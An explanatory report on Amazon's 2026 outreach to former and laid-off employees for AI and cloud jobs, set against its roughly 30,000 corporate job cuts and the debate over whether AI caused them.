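# Amazon's Recruitment of Former and Laid-off Employees for AI and Cloud Jobs

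## What did Amazon do, and how is it known?

By September 2026, Amazon recruiters were emailing former employees to invite them to talk about open jobs, including jobs in artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud computing. The news site Business Insider obtained some of these emails and reported on them on about 22 September. Technology companies often rehire former employees, but Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate roles since October 2025, and a spokesperson told Business Insider that laid-off workers could be among those invited back.

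Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet instead of owning them. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computing power, storage and AI services. Amazon also has an organization that works on AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. For instance, a chatbot can tell a customer how to return shoes, while an agent might find the order, book the courier and issue the refund. In machine learning, which recruiters tend to pair with AI as "AI/ML", programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

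Much of the confusion about this episode comes from the employment terms. In a layoff, an employer ends a person's job because it is removing the role. "Former employees" is a broader term that also covers people who resigned or were dismissed for poor work. Corporate employees are Amazon's office workers, not its warehouse and delivery staff.

Amazon has used the term "boomerang employee" in its recruiting for years. AWS (2022), an article for job seekers, defined it as "someone who leaves a company and gets rehired at a later date", and gave the example of Jen Letourneau, who came back in 2019 after five years away. The article is mostly about people who tried working elsewhere and then chose to return. Its definition also covers people Amazon laid off, although "leaves" usually suggests a choice. The prospect of Amazon rehiring laid-off workers made the story news.

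### The report and its sources

Business Insider's evidence was emails from Amazon recruiters to former employees and answers from an Amazon spokesperson, Haley Silva. The most detailed retelling is 凤凰网's *内部邮件曝光* (2026) ("Internal emails exposed"), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT Home that the news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng) carried. It went online at 17:14 Chinese time on 23 September, which was 05:14 in New York, so Business Insider had published by then, probably on the 22nd or early on the 23rd.

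The personal finance site Moneywise then had its own exchange with Silva. *Amazon cuts jobs, then turns to former employees for help* (Ramesh, 2026) relayed it on 25 September in The American Bazaar, a news site aimed at Indian Americans. The coverage draws on no original reporting beyond the emails and the two exchanges with Silva. Articles appeared in English, Chinese, Russian and Swedish within three days, but those that describe the emails credit Business Insider for them, so the number of articles does not show how strong the evidence is.

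Emails like these are better evidence of what particular recruiters wrote than of company policy. A recruiter at a company of Amazon's size typically works for one part of it, with its own vacancies and managers, and may know little about what recruiters elsewhere are doing.

### The AI agent organization's email

In August 2026 Amazon's AI agent organization, which AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian oversees, contacted former employees who had worked on AI and machine learning. One recruiter called the effort "Swami's Boomerang Reengagement Initiative". Business Standard's *Amazon reaches out to former workers for AI, cloud jobs* (2026) dated the contact to "last month" on 24 September, and 凤凰网 had given the same timing a day earlier.

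The messages invited recipients to discuss openings but did not offer them jobs. In the usual tone of recruiting mail, one recruiter wrote that a lot had changed since the recipient's time at Amazon and that "there's some really compelling work happening across AI/ML right now". Business Standard quotes the line from "one email" without naming the sender's organization. *Amazon зовёт обратно сотрудников, которых сама уволила* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a pseudonymous article on the Russian technology site iXBT, attributes it to the AI agent organization's recruiter, which is likely because the line is about AI work.

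The initiative's name is the best evidence that somebody planned the outreach. A recruiter who refers to an initiative, attaches a vice president's name to it and writes to people with a particular background is presumably working from a list, and probably on somebody's instructions, rather than contacting a few former colleagues to fill one vacancy. Still, the name comes from a single recruiter's email. None of the accounts reports that Sivasubramanian ordered the outreach or that Amazon used the name anywhere else. Darth Sahara describes it as a program for the return of former employees, but a phrase in an email isn't enough to establish that.

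Amazon is probably recruiting former employees because it is competing with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for people with AI and cloud skills, and it already has a record of how its former staff worked.

### The finance recruiter's email

In the other email, a recruiter for AWS's finance organization offered a shortened interview process to one former employee who had left on good terms. 凤凰网 reports that the person needed to pass only one fairly brief round of interviews before moving to the offer stage, while Business Standard describes an expedited process that could lead to a job offer. Business Standard's more cautious wording is safer, since the person could presumably still have failed the interview.

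The recruiter also asked whether a main reason the person left was Amazon's return-to-office rule, which has required corporate employees to work in an office five days a week since January 2025. The recruiter expressed understanding of such concerns and said the answer would help Amazon consider the person's preferences on remote work and location in future contacts. No account mentions an offer of remote work, and Silva said that Amazon's office requirements had not changed, so the recruiter seems to have been gathering information for later approaches.

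This email supports Amazon's claim that it is rehiring across the company, because it shows a recruiter outside AI doing much the same thing as the recruiters in AI. But the evidence for the "cloud jobs" in the headlines looks rather thin. Amazon did tell former employees about openings in cloud computing, according to 凤凰网, but the only approach outside AI described in detail came from the finance side of the division that sells cloud services. The published details don't mention engineers returning to run data centers.

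Later accounts also generalized from the finance email. In *Amazon kryper till korset* (roughly "Amazon eats humble pie"), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, Stenlund (2026) wrote that AWS's finance organization offered former employees a shorter process "in some cases". Darth Sahara likewise wrote that recruiters are offering shorter interviews, and added that they are finding out why former employees left. Both statements may be true, but the published evidence for them is one message to one person. Stenlund is more careful about the office question, saying that a recruiter asked it in at least one case.

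### Amazon's reply

Silva told Business Insider that rehiring former employees is a normal and longstanding practice throughout the company, and that Amazon had not started a new program for AI or cloud computing. She said that people Amazon has laid off can be eligible. Recruiters were filling current openings and were not specifically seeking people who had left because of the return-to-office rule.

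Silva gave Moneywise the same account. According to Ramesh, Amazon rejected the description of the outreach as a new hiring strategy specific to AI and repeated that its office rules were unchanged. A sentence about Amazon always being interested in "connecting with talented people" appears word for word in both exchanges, which suggests a prepared statement. The Moneywise exchange therefore confirms that Amazon was standing by its position, but it is not independent evidence that the position is correct.

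Some evidence supports the word "longstanding". AWS wrote about its boomerang employees in 2022, and in 2023 Ian Wilson, an AWS vice president for human resources, raised the idea of inviting laid-off workers back, according to Gizmodo's *Leaked Audio Suggests Amazon Is Considering Giving Laid Off Workers Their Jobs*. Wilson's suggestion, made at a staff meeting, doesn't establish that rehiring them was already a practice, but it does show that the idea existed well before the latest cuts.

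Silva does not dispute the emails in any of the accounts, and her reply is compatible with them. A company can routinely rehire former employees while one of its organizations runs its own drive in a particular month. Silva denied that there was a new program for AI or cloud jobs. That leaves open whether the AI agent organization was writing to more former employees in August than a year earlier, which we would need to know to say whether anything had changed.

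Silva said that Amazon's practices on rehiring and interviews are consistent across the company, which seems slightly at odds with the finance email. If they are consistent, a shortened interview should be open to any returning employee in a similar position, including one whom Amazon had laid off. Otherwise, the finance recruiter was offering something special. Her statement does not make clear which is true.

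### Did laid-off workers receive the emails?

Several headlines described Amazon as trying to bring back workers it had laid off. Hale's (2026) article for the technology site TechRadar is titled *Amazon is looking to hire back 'boomerang' workers it previously laid off*, and the title of Darth Sahara's piece means "Amazon is calling back employees it fired itself". The headline of the news agency dpa-AFX's article, *Amazon Reaches Out To Former Employees For AI And Cloud Jobs* (2026), mentions only "former employees", but its first sentence states that Amazon was contacting some who were laid off.

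In *Amazon Reaches Out To Former Employees For AI, Machine Learning And Cloud*, a 24 September article for India's Free Press Journal, Kumar wrote that Amazon was contacting people it had laid off "during recent job cuts". Stenlund also wrote that some of the people contacted had recently lost their jobs.

Silva said only that laid-off people can be eligible, which would be true even if no recruiter had written to one. Ramesh cites the recruiter emails for the claim that Amazon had contacted some laid-off workers, but the published descriptions of the emails do not identify any recipient as a laid-off worker. 凤凰网 opens by saying that Amazon had laid off some of the people it was now inviting back, then describes both approaches at length without connecting either to such a person.

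The finance email, by contrast, most likely went to someone who had resigned after Amazon began calling its staff back to the office. The recruiter asked whether the office rule was a main reason for leaving, which assumes that the person chose to leave. The question would be strange if Amazon had removed the person's role, since the reason for leaving would be in Amazon's own files. This is an inference from the wording and could be wrong, because the recruiter may have pasted the question from a template or may not have checked how the person left.

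The AI agent organization's email offers less evidence of how its recipients left Amazon. Its remark about how much had changed would fit someone who resigned in 2023 and, almost as well, someone who lost a job in October 2025, given how far AI had advanced in the ten months before the email was sent. Former AI and machine-learning staff could have left Amazon in many ways.

Some laid-off workers were quite likely on the list, although the published details do not include an example. Amazon had just removed tens of thousands of corporate roles, it treats at least some of the people affected as eligible, and a recruiter collecting the names of former AI staff would have to leave them out deliberately. Business Insider may also know more about the recipients than it printed, since it got the emails from a source. Amazon has not denied that it invited some laid-off workers to apply.

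The claim that Amazon wanted back people it had *recently* laid off needs still more evidence. Amazon also made large cuts in 2023, when it planned to lay off 18,000 employees. Someone laid off then would fit Silva's description as well as someone laid off in 2026, but rehiring them after three years would not suggest that Amazon regretted its latest cuts. Stenlund suggests that some of the layoffs may have been premature. Showing that would require finding people laid off since October 2025 whom Amazon had asked to return, preferably to work similar to their old jobs.

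### How many people?

It is not publicly known how many former employees Amazon contacted, interviewed and hired. The accounts mention "some" former employees for the AI agent organization and one person for AWS finance. Silva's reported answers include no figures, and none of the coverage names anyone who has returned to Amazon because of the emails.

The AI agent organization might have written to a few dozen specialists whom its managers remembered, or to everybody with the right job title who had left in the past five years. The emails that Business Insider saw could have come from either. Any estimate of how many of the 30,000 lost roles Amazon is now refilling with former staff would be a guess. Even a count of the emails would not be enough, because an invitation to talk may not lead to an interview, and an interview may not lead to a job. The useful figure would be the number of people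 who accepted an offer, split between those who had resigned and those Amazon had laid off, but Amazon has not published it.

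## Who lost their jobs in the cuts of 30,000?

Software engineers were the largest group laid off in Washington state, where Amazon has its headquarters, and many managers, recruiters and human resources staff also lost their jobs. Some of those laid off had the AI and cloud skills that Amazon's recruiters were looking for by August 2026, but the company has not published how many.

### Two large rounds

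On 28 October 2025, Amazon told employees that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. On 28 January 2026, it announced about 16,000 more cuts, completing a downsizing that had begun the year before, according to *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster DW. Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, wrote in the company's January memo that many teams had finished reorganizing in October, but others had needed longer. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire noted in October that Reuters had already reported a possible total of 30,000, so the second round was probably planned early on.

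The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. In its October memo, Amazon expected "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles" after cutting in some areas and hiring in others, which sounds like a net figure. In January, it said the cuts would affect about 16,000 roles, with no allowance for hiring. If the October figure was net, more than 14,000 people lost a role in that round. News outlets treat both figures as counts of layoffs, which is probably close enough.

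Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees and 1.56 million employees in total, according to Fortune (2025). The 30,000 roles were about 8.6% of its corporate workforce and 1.9% of its whole workforce. The October round was 4.0% of the corporate total and the January round 4.6%. The 8.6% figure is more useful for an office worker, since most of Amazon's staff work in warehouses and delivery. Amazon kept hiring throughout, so neither percentage measures the change in headcount.

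The 30,000 job cuts were the largest corporate reduction in Amazon's history, according to GeekWire. The previous record was 27,000 jobs cut in 2022 and 2023, including the 18,000 layoffs Amazon planned in early 2023.

### Smaller rounds before and after the emails

Galetti wrote in January that announcing broad reductions every few months was "not our plan", but that every team would keep making adjustments. *Robots Rise, Humans Fall* (Ekpotu, 2026) reported that Amazon cut at least 100 white-collar jobs in its robotics division in March 2026. In May, Amazon cut what a spokesperson called a "small number" of jobs in Selling Partner Services, the group that supports outside merchants on its marketplace (Vimal, 2026). On 22 July, it cut an undisclosed number of roles in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) organization (Quartz, 2026).

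Two more rounds of cuts came after the news about the recruiters' emails. In early October 2026, Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs in the United States, India and the United Kingdom, mainly in the division that runs its shopping site, according to *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) listed customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering among the affected teams.

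The cuts of 1 December also numbered fewer than 1,000. They affected Kindle, books, HR and Amazon Business, according to Betz's *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) explains that the figure came from one person familiar with the matter, who spoke to Reuters, while GeekWire reported a few hundred employees. Amazon told a Seattle television station only that the cuts involved a "relatively small number of roles", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). "Fewer than 1,000" is best read as an upper limit for both rounds.

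Both rounds seem to be new cuts rather than part of the 30,000. Betz reports that Amazon confirmed the December round was new, and Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser attributed it to changes in team structure "in particular businesses". Amazon did deny that another set of layoffs was new. A notice of 95 job cuts in Washington became public on 3 November, and a spokesperson said these were part of the retail layoffs already reported, according to Bishop (2026), in *Filing*. KIRO 7 repeats that denial in its article on the December cuts, so readers could mistakenly think it refers to those cuts.

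The timing of the November notice is also odd. The first of the 95 were due to leave on 7 December after at least 90 days' notice, so Amazon must have told them by about 8 September. That was a month before the retail cuts became public and two weeks before Business Insider reported that Amazon was writing to former employees.

The table lists the rounds in order. Its last column gives the jobs in Amazon's notices to Washington state, according to GeekWire, KIRO 7 and FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations*.

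| Date | Part of Amazon | Roles cut worldwide | Jobs in Washington notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Corporate teams across the company | About 14,000 | 2,303 |
| December 2025 (notice) | Individual teams | Not published | 84 |
| 28 January 2026 | Corporate teams across the company | About 16,000 | 2,198 |
| March 2026 | Robotics | At least 100 | None reported |
| May 2026 | Selling Partner Services | "Small number" | None reported |
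| 2 July 2026 (notice) | Technology jobs in Seattle and Bellevue | Not published | 57 |
| 22 July 2026 | AGI organization | Not published | Not reported separately |
| 31 August 2026 (notice) | Offices in Seattle and Bellevue, and a site in Sumner | Not published | 121 |
| October 2026 | Mainly retail | Fewer than 1,000 | 95 |
| 1 December 2026 | Kindle, books, Amazon Business, human resources | Fewer than 1,000 | None reported |

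A fair guess for the total is 31,000 to 32,000, if the rounds without published figures were small. The 121 people in the August notice included both corporate and fulfillment workers (Schlosser, 2026, *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*). The table also omits about 400 people in Washington who lost their jobs because Amazon was closing its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh stores. GeekWire counts them separately from the corporate layoffs.

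### Why 30,000 roles does not mean 30,000 departures

Amazon counts the roles it cuts, and someone whose role is cut can stay at the company in another job. In both large rounds, Amazon gave most affected US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. In other countries, the period varied with local law. In October, Amazon also said its recruiters would prioritize internal candidates. In its January notice to Washington state, Amazon said that anyone who secured a transfer before their separation date would remain employed.

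*US WARN layoff notices*, an unofficial collection of state filings, gives 26 January 2026 as the effective date for the October cuts in Washington, 90 days after the announcement. GeekWire reported that employees cut in the January round would leave between 28 April and late June.

Leaving aside the doubt about October's figure, 30,000 is closer to an upper limit on departures than a count of them. Amazon has not published how many people transferred to other roles at the company. If one in ten did, about 27,000 left, and if one in four did, 22,500 left.

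The internal search also affected which people recruiters could later invite back. A machine-learning engineer presumably had a better chance of finding a new team than a recruiter did, because Amazon was still hiring in what Galetti called strategic areas. If so, some of the people with the most useful skills would have stayed at Amazon. But they could also find work elsewhere most easily, and Amazon did not require anyone to look for an internal job to receive severance.

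Employees who found no new role, or chose not to look for one, were eligible for severance pay, help finding a job elsewhere and, where applicable, health insurance benefits. Neither memo gives an amount. Terms in the smaller rounds were similar. For the 84 jobs in the December 2025 notice, GeekWire reported 90 days of full pay and benefits, transitional health coverage and job placement services. Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon told the AGI staff it cut in July that they would have 90 days of pay and benefits and would also remain eligible for severance.

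Amazon voluntarily provided 30 of the 90 days. The law already requires 60 days' notice of a layoff this large, according to Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*.

### Which occupations?

The best public evidence on occupations comes from WARN notices, which US law requires employers to give before large layoffs. Washington's version of the law covers an employer that lays off 50 or more full-time workers at one site within 30 days, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. The employer must list the workers' job titles, and the state publishes the notice without the workers' personal details. Amazon's notices for the two large rounds cover 4,501 people in Washington, or 15% of the 30,000.

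Software development engineers held more than 600 of the 2,303 local jobs Amazon cut in October 2025, just over a quarter, according to GeekWire's analysis of the list. More than 500 had manager-level titles. Axios reported in *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) that the cuts hit engineering and recruiting particularly hard. About 1,800 of the jobs were in Seattle, including 361 in a single office tower, and 116 belonged to remote workers. Legal, tax, advertising sales and gaming staff also lost jobs.

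Two weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Amazon was preparing to cut up to 15% of its human resources staff. Amazon declined to comment, and whether the cuts reached 15% is unknown. Recruiting did lose jobs, however, so the recruiters who wrote to former employees in 2026 worked in a department that Amazon had recently cut.

January's list was more technical than October's. GeekWire found that over half of the 2,198 jobs were in Amazon's core product and engineering organizations, with few of the legal, tax and advertising sales jobs that had been on October's list. Software engineers were again the largest group. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*, from CRN, a trade publication for technology sellers, reported hundreds of cuts across their three most junior grades. It also reported cuts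 to directors of finance, software development and research science.

Software engineers are probably one of the largest groups of Amazon's office workers in Seattle, so even random cuts would remove many of them. Being the largest group in the filings therefore doesn't mean that Amazon singled them out. The filings don't include how many software engineers Amazon employed before the cuts, which we would need to know whether they lost their jobs at a higher rate than others.

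Counting titles that contain the word "manager" can exaggerate how many bosses left, because a program manager or product manager at a technology company may have nobody reporting to them. GeekWire's better evidence is the large number of "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" jobs in software and product teams on the January list, which fits Amazon's stated aim of removing layers of management.

Washington may also be unrepresentative, because Amazon's headquarters there probably has more senior staff and engineers than a sales office would. *US WARN layoff notices* lists another 433 jobs in Santa Clara County, California, 135 in New York and 240 in New Jersey with the same separation date as January's cuts in Washington. With the Washington jobs, the total is about 3,000, less than a fifth of the 16,000. The collection is incomplete, so other states may have more notices, but none would cover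 Amazon's staff abroad. Small layoffs can also fall below the legal threshold for notice. The 84 jobs in the December notice became public only because a new Washington law requires employers to disclose all terminations within 90 days of an earlier notice.

### How many had AI or cloud skills?

AWS employees lost jobs in both large rounds of cuts. A Reuters report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) listed AWS among the departments that lost staff in October, alongside devices, advertising, Prime Video and human resources. In January, according to CIO Africa, employees from several AWS units and people working on the Alexa voice assistant told Reuters or wrote online that they had lost their jobs. Some AWS staff had learned of the plan a day early, when Amazon mistakenly sent them an email that appeared to call it "Project Dawn".

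The number of AWS employees cut in the January round is unknown. CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* reports that AWS declined to provide it. State filings don't show it either, because they list job titles and work addresses, and a "software development engineer" in Seattle could have worked on cloud storage, the shopping site or Prime Video.

CRN found applied scientists, research scientists, solutions architects and senior managers of applied science on the January list. Applied scientists at Amazon often build machine-learning systems, and solutions architects typically help customers design what they run on a cloud service, so at least some people in Washington with AI or cloud skills received notice that month. CRN reports that applied scientists were also among October's 14,000, but it gives no count for any of these titles.

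If software engineers held the same share of all 14,000 roles cut in October as they did in the Washington figures, just over a quarter, Amazon would have cut about 3,600 of them in that round. This estimate assumes that Seattle is representative of the whole company. It suggests only that thousands of former employees are probably available for technical jobs. Far fewer may be able to do the work of an AI agent team, since most software engineers are not AI specialists.

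July's cuts are the clearest example of Amazon laying off people with AI skills. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed human abilities, but Amazon's AGI organization also builds the company's current models, including the Nova family. Employees who worked on model customization and post-training wrote on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs, according to People Matters' *Amazon cuts AGI jobs after laying off more than 30,000 employees*, citing CNBC. Post-training adjusts a model after its main training, for example to make it better at following instructions. Outlook Business' *Amazon cuts jobs within its artificial general intelligence unit* reported other posts from staff in the organization's data services and information teams. Such posts are decent evidence of which teams lost people, but they aren't a reliable way to estimate how many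 people lost their jobs.

The August notice to Washington state may cover part of this round. It includes 49 people at one building in Bellevue, from entry-level engineers and applied scientists to a vice president of legal, according to Schlosser. FOX 13 Seattle reports that 66 of the 121 would leave by 20 October, which is exactly 90 days after 22 July. The match could be a coincidence, and Amazon gave no reason for the layoffs in the notice.

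The people who lost AGI jobs in July are unlikely to have received the AI agent organization's emails in August, even if their skills were a good match. Most of those in the US would still have been on Amazon's payroll because they received 90 days of pay, and they could have applied to the agent organization as internal candidates. January's layoffs fit the timing better. An applied scientist who lost a role in January would have left between late April and late June, one to four months before the recruiters began emailing.

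## Did AI cause the cuts?

AI likely contributed to Amazon's 30,000 job cuts indirectly, because executives expected to need fewer office workers and wanted to move money into AI. It had probably not taken over the work of those 30,000 people when Amazon cut their roles, and Amazon has not claimed that it had. Amazon's own explanation, that it had too many layers of management, also fits part of the evidence. Nobody outside the company can say how many roles Amazon cut for each reason.

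### Amazon's changing explanation

In June 2025, four months before the first large round of cuts, chief executive Andy Jassy wrote to employees about generative AI. He said that some existing jobs at Amazon would require fewer people, while other kinds of work would require more. According to GeekWire, he added that the net effect was hard to know but that he expected AI to shrink the total corporate workforce "in the next few years". The "soon" in CBS News' headline, *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*, is a bit stronger than what he wrote.

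In her message of 28 October 2025, Beth Galetti instead presented AI as a reason for Amazon to move faster. She described the 14,000 job cuts as a continuation of Amazon's work to remove layers and bureaucracy, and as a way of "shifting resources" to its "biggest bets". To explain why a company that was performing well would cut jobs, she wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and let companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner to keep up. She did not write that AI could do the jobs of the people who were leaving.

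Two days later, Jassy told investors on a call that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) reports that he gave culture as the reason. He meant that years of fast growth had left Amazon with more people and more layers. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* quotes him saying that such a company can "weaken the ownership" of its people without realizing it. Fortune (2025) described this as "a mismatched cultural fit", which is misleading because Jassy was talking about how Amazon was organized, not whether the people it laid off fitted in.

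In her January 2026 message, Galetti repeated the points about layers, ownership and bureaucracy but did not mention AI. She came closest when she said the world was "changing faster than ever".

Amazon's statement on the cuts of December 2026 didn't mention AI either. Its spokesperson, Brad Glasser, told KIRO 7 that the company was always reviewing its team structures so that it could "move fast as we innovate for customers". Grace L. (2026) presented this as a denial that AI was to blame in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, an article for the entertainment site Baller Alert. But the only statement she quotes is Glasser's, so the denial may be the one Jassy made the year before.

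These statements can all be true, since Jassy's forecast covered several years and "not right now, at least" doesn't rule it out. Still, in seven months Amazon went from giving AI as the reason its workforce would shrink to not mentioning AI. "Not really financially driven" is also hard to reconcile with Galetti's "shifting resources", because moving money from one group of jobs to another is a financial decision even when the company doesn't need to save.

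### Four explanations and what they predict

The table sets out what we would expect to see if each explanation were the main one.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Cuts in tasks that AI can do, in teams that were already using it, with little need to fill the same jobs again |
| Managers expect that AI soon will | Cuts before anyone has measured the savings, and some rehiring for the same jobs if the managers were too optimistic |
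| Amazon is cutting payroll to help pay for data centers | Cuts despite high profits, while spending on data centers grows, with expensive staff at risk whatever they do |
| Amazon is removing management layers added during pandemic hiring | Managers losing their jobs at a higher rate than other staff, in one large correction followed by smaller ones |

Several of these explanations could apply to a single layoff. For example, a vice president with a smaller budget might remove a layer of managers and count on coding tools to help the remaining engineers keep up.

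### Who went, and when

Software engineers were the largest group in the Washington filings, and hundreds of them were in junior grades. This fits the two explanations about AI better than it fits Amazon's, because coding is one of the things AI does best and junior engineers don't manage anybody. But it doesn't show whether AI was already doing their work or managers only hoped it would. Engineers are also expensive, so a company trying to free up money for data centers might well cut them.

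The evidence that the October cuts fell mainly on managers is weaker than some coverage suggests. Fortune reported that the cuts "mostly affected middle managers", but only a little over a fifth of the jobs in Amazon's October notice to Washington state had manager-level titles, and some of those people probably managed nobody. The share may have been higher elsewhere. Managers could also have been cut disproportionately if they made up, say, only a tenth of the staff beforehand, but Amazon has not published their share.

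The cuts were also broad. CRN reports that Amazon recorded the severance costs mainly under technology and infrastructure, sales and marketing, and general administration, which cover most kinds of office work. It would be surprising if AI had become good enough to replace people in all of these areas in the same month. It seems more likely that senior managers asked many teams to shrink, and the teams found different ways to do it. Some jobs would have gone whatever the reason for the cuts. For example, a company that plans to employ fewer people needs fewer recruiters, whether or not AI can screen résumés.

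Amazon confirmed the July 2026 cuts in its AGI organization to the Seattle station KIRO 7 (*Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group*, 2026). A change of priorities within AI seems a more plausible explanation for them than pandemic hiring or replacement by AI, which are both unlikely reasons to cut a unit that builds AI models.

The timing gives Amazon's explanation some support. Galetti wrote that Jassy had posted a note on strengthening culture and teams in 2024, and that many employees had since worked on reducing layers. Jassy's note came before his memo on AI, so Amazon did not invent the explanation about layers afterwards to hide an AI program. Hallam reported that Amazon has also said it hired too many people during the pandemic. But Amazon had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, and the end of 2025 is rather late to correct a hiring boom that began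 in 2020.

Amazon included estimated severance costs for the planned cuts in its results for the third quarter, which ended on 30 September 2025. It had therefore probably settled much of the plan by then, about three months after Jassy's memo. That left little time to introduce AI tools across dozens of teams, measure the savings and decide which employees were no longer needed. Some teams had been using the tools for longer, but given the schedule, managers seem more likely to have acted on a forecast than on measured savings.

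What happened after January 2026 is, I think, the best evidence against the idea that AI had already replaced the workers.

AI models improved a great deal during 2026, so if they had been driving the layoffs, the rounds should have grown. Instead, the two that followed in October and December each removed fewer than 1,000 roles. This pattern fits one large reorganization followed by small adjustments. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can also shrink by leaving vacancies empty, which layoff counts don't include.

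### Profits and the cost of data centers

Amazon was not in financial distress when it made the January cuts. In the last quarter it had reported before them, its profit rose nearly 40% to about $21 billion on revenue of more than $180 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs*. But a profitable company can still choose to spend money on data centers rather than salaries.

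The layoffs can't be how Amazon funds its data centers, because the savings would cover only a small part of the cost. If each role cost Amazon $250,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is a guess, cutting 30,000 roles would save $7.5 billion a year. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *AI Open Letter* refers to a plan to spend $150 billion on new data centers. Paying for that from the savings alone would take 20 years. Saving $7.5 billion a year would still matter to the company, though.

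The research firm Gartner's *First Take* (2025), published on the day of the October announcement, favored a version of this explanation. It described the cuts as a likely "talent remix" that moved resources to high-priority areas, rather than a direct result of AI making staff more productive. Gartner's analysts had only hours to study the news, so this is an informed opinion that does little to test the explanation. Grace L. writes that Microsoft has openly cited its rising AI investment as one reason for its own cuts, while Amazon has rejected that description of its layoffs.

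### Was AI doing the work in the affected teams?

Amazon was using AI for some of the kinds of work that the laid-off employees did. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Jassy said AI agents were handling coding, analytics and research at the company. According to Retail Dive, he wrote in his June memo that Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications.

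Neither fact connects a tool to a lost job. An application that engineers are still building hasn't replaced anyone, and an agent that writes code may save an engineer an hour a day without making the engineer unnecessary. Useful evidence would compare a team's output and staffing before and after it adopted a tool, but Amazon has published none for the teams it cut. Even figures on how much employees use AI might mislead, because Amazon workers had started gaming an internal leaderboard of AI use, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

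The same article, from a trade publication for personnel managers, says an AI plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify which work will be redesigned. That is a decent rule of thumb, and Galetti didn't name a task that AI had taken over in either of her messages. Amazon may have a list of such tasks, but unless it releases one, the claim that AI already did the work rests mostly on what AI could do in general.

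### What employees objected to

More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed the open letter, along with over 4,000 supporters from outside the company. They addressed it to Jassy and his senior team and called for a more responsible rollout of AI. On jobs, the employees complained that Amazon was forcing them to use AI while "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us".

The signatories also said the rollout came with higher expected output, shorter deadlines, orders to build AI tools for wasteful purposes, and little investment in their careers. If this is typical, managers were raising targets because they believed AI would make up the difference, and employees were making up at least some of it themselves. That would fit job cuts based on expected gains from AI. But the signatories were self-selected, equal to about 0.3% of Amazon's corporate workforce, and joined a campaign that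 already opposed the company's approach.

Besides their concerns about jobs, they wrote that Amazon's annual emissions had grown by roughly 35% since 2019, despite its promise to reach net zero by 2040, and that new data centers would use scarce water and keep coal plants open. They also objected to Amazon's work for the military and for immigration enforcement.

Jassy had already made Amazon's case on jobs. He told employees that AI would make their work "even more exciting and fun", a phrase the signatories quote and dispute, and would free them for innovation and more valuable tasks. Both sides could be describing real experiences, since a tool that removes dull work can also lead a manager to ask for twice as much of the other work. But Jassy's answer doesn't help the people whose jobs disappear, and he had told employees to expect fewer jobs overall.

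### How many US layoffs do employers blame on AI?

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the employer's stated reason. Employers cited AI for 142,393 planned cuts from January to November 2026, about 21% of the total, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). They cited it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025, just under 5% of that year's total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025).

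The number of cuts blamed on AI therefore rose by 160%, while AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled, from 5% to 21%. The share grew faster because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), the firm's own account of the November figures, puts the total at 692,510, down 41% from 1,170,821 a year earlier. Government cuts fell by 92%, which accounts for more than half of the drop. The large government cuts of 2025 had lowered AI's share that year, so the rise in share overstates the growth in layoffs blamed on AI.

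The number of cuts that employers blamed on AI varied widely by month, from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's abilities did not decline between May and October, so a few large announcements probably explain most of the variation. Some announcements also concern cuts planned years ahead. Procter & Gamble announced a plan in November to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, although Blumenfeld does not say whether the company blamed AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI and were tying it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Those employers seem to be acting partly on what they expect AI to do.

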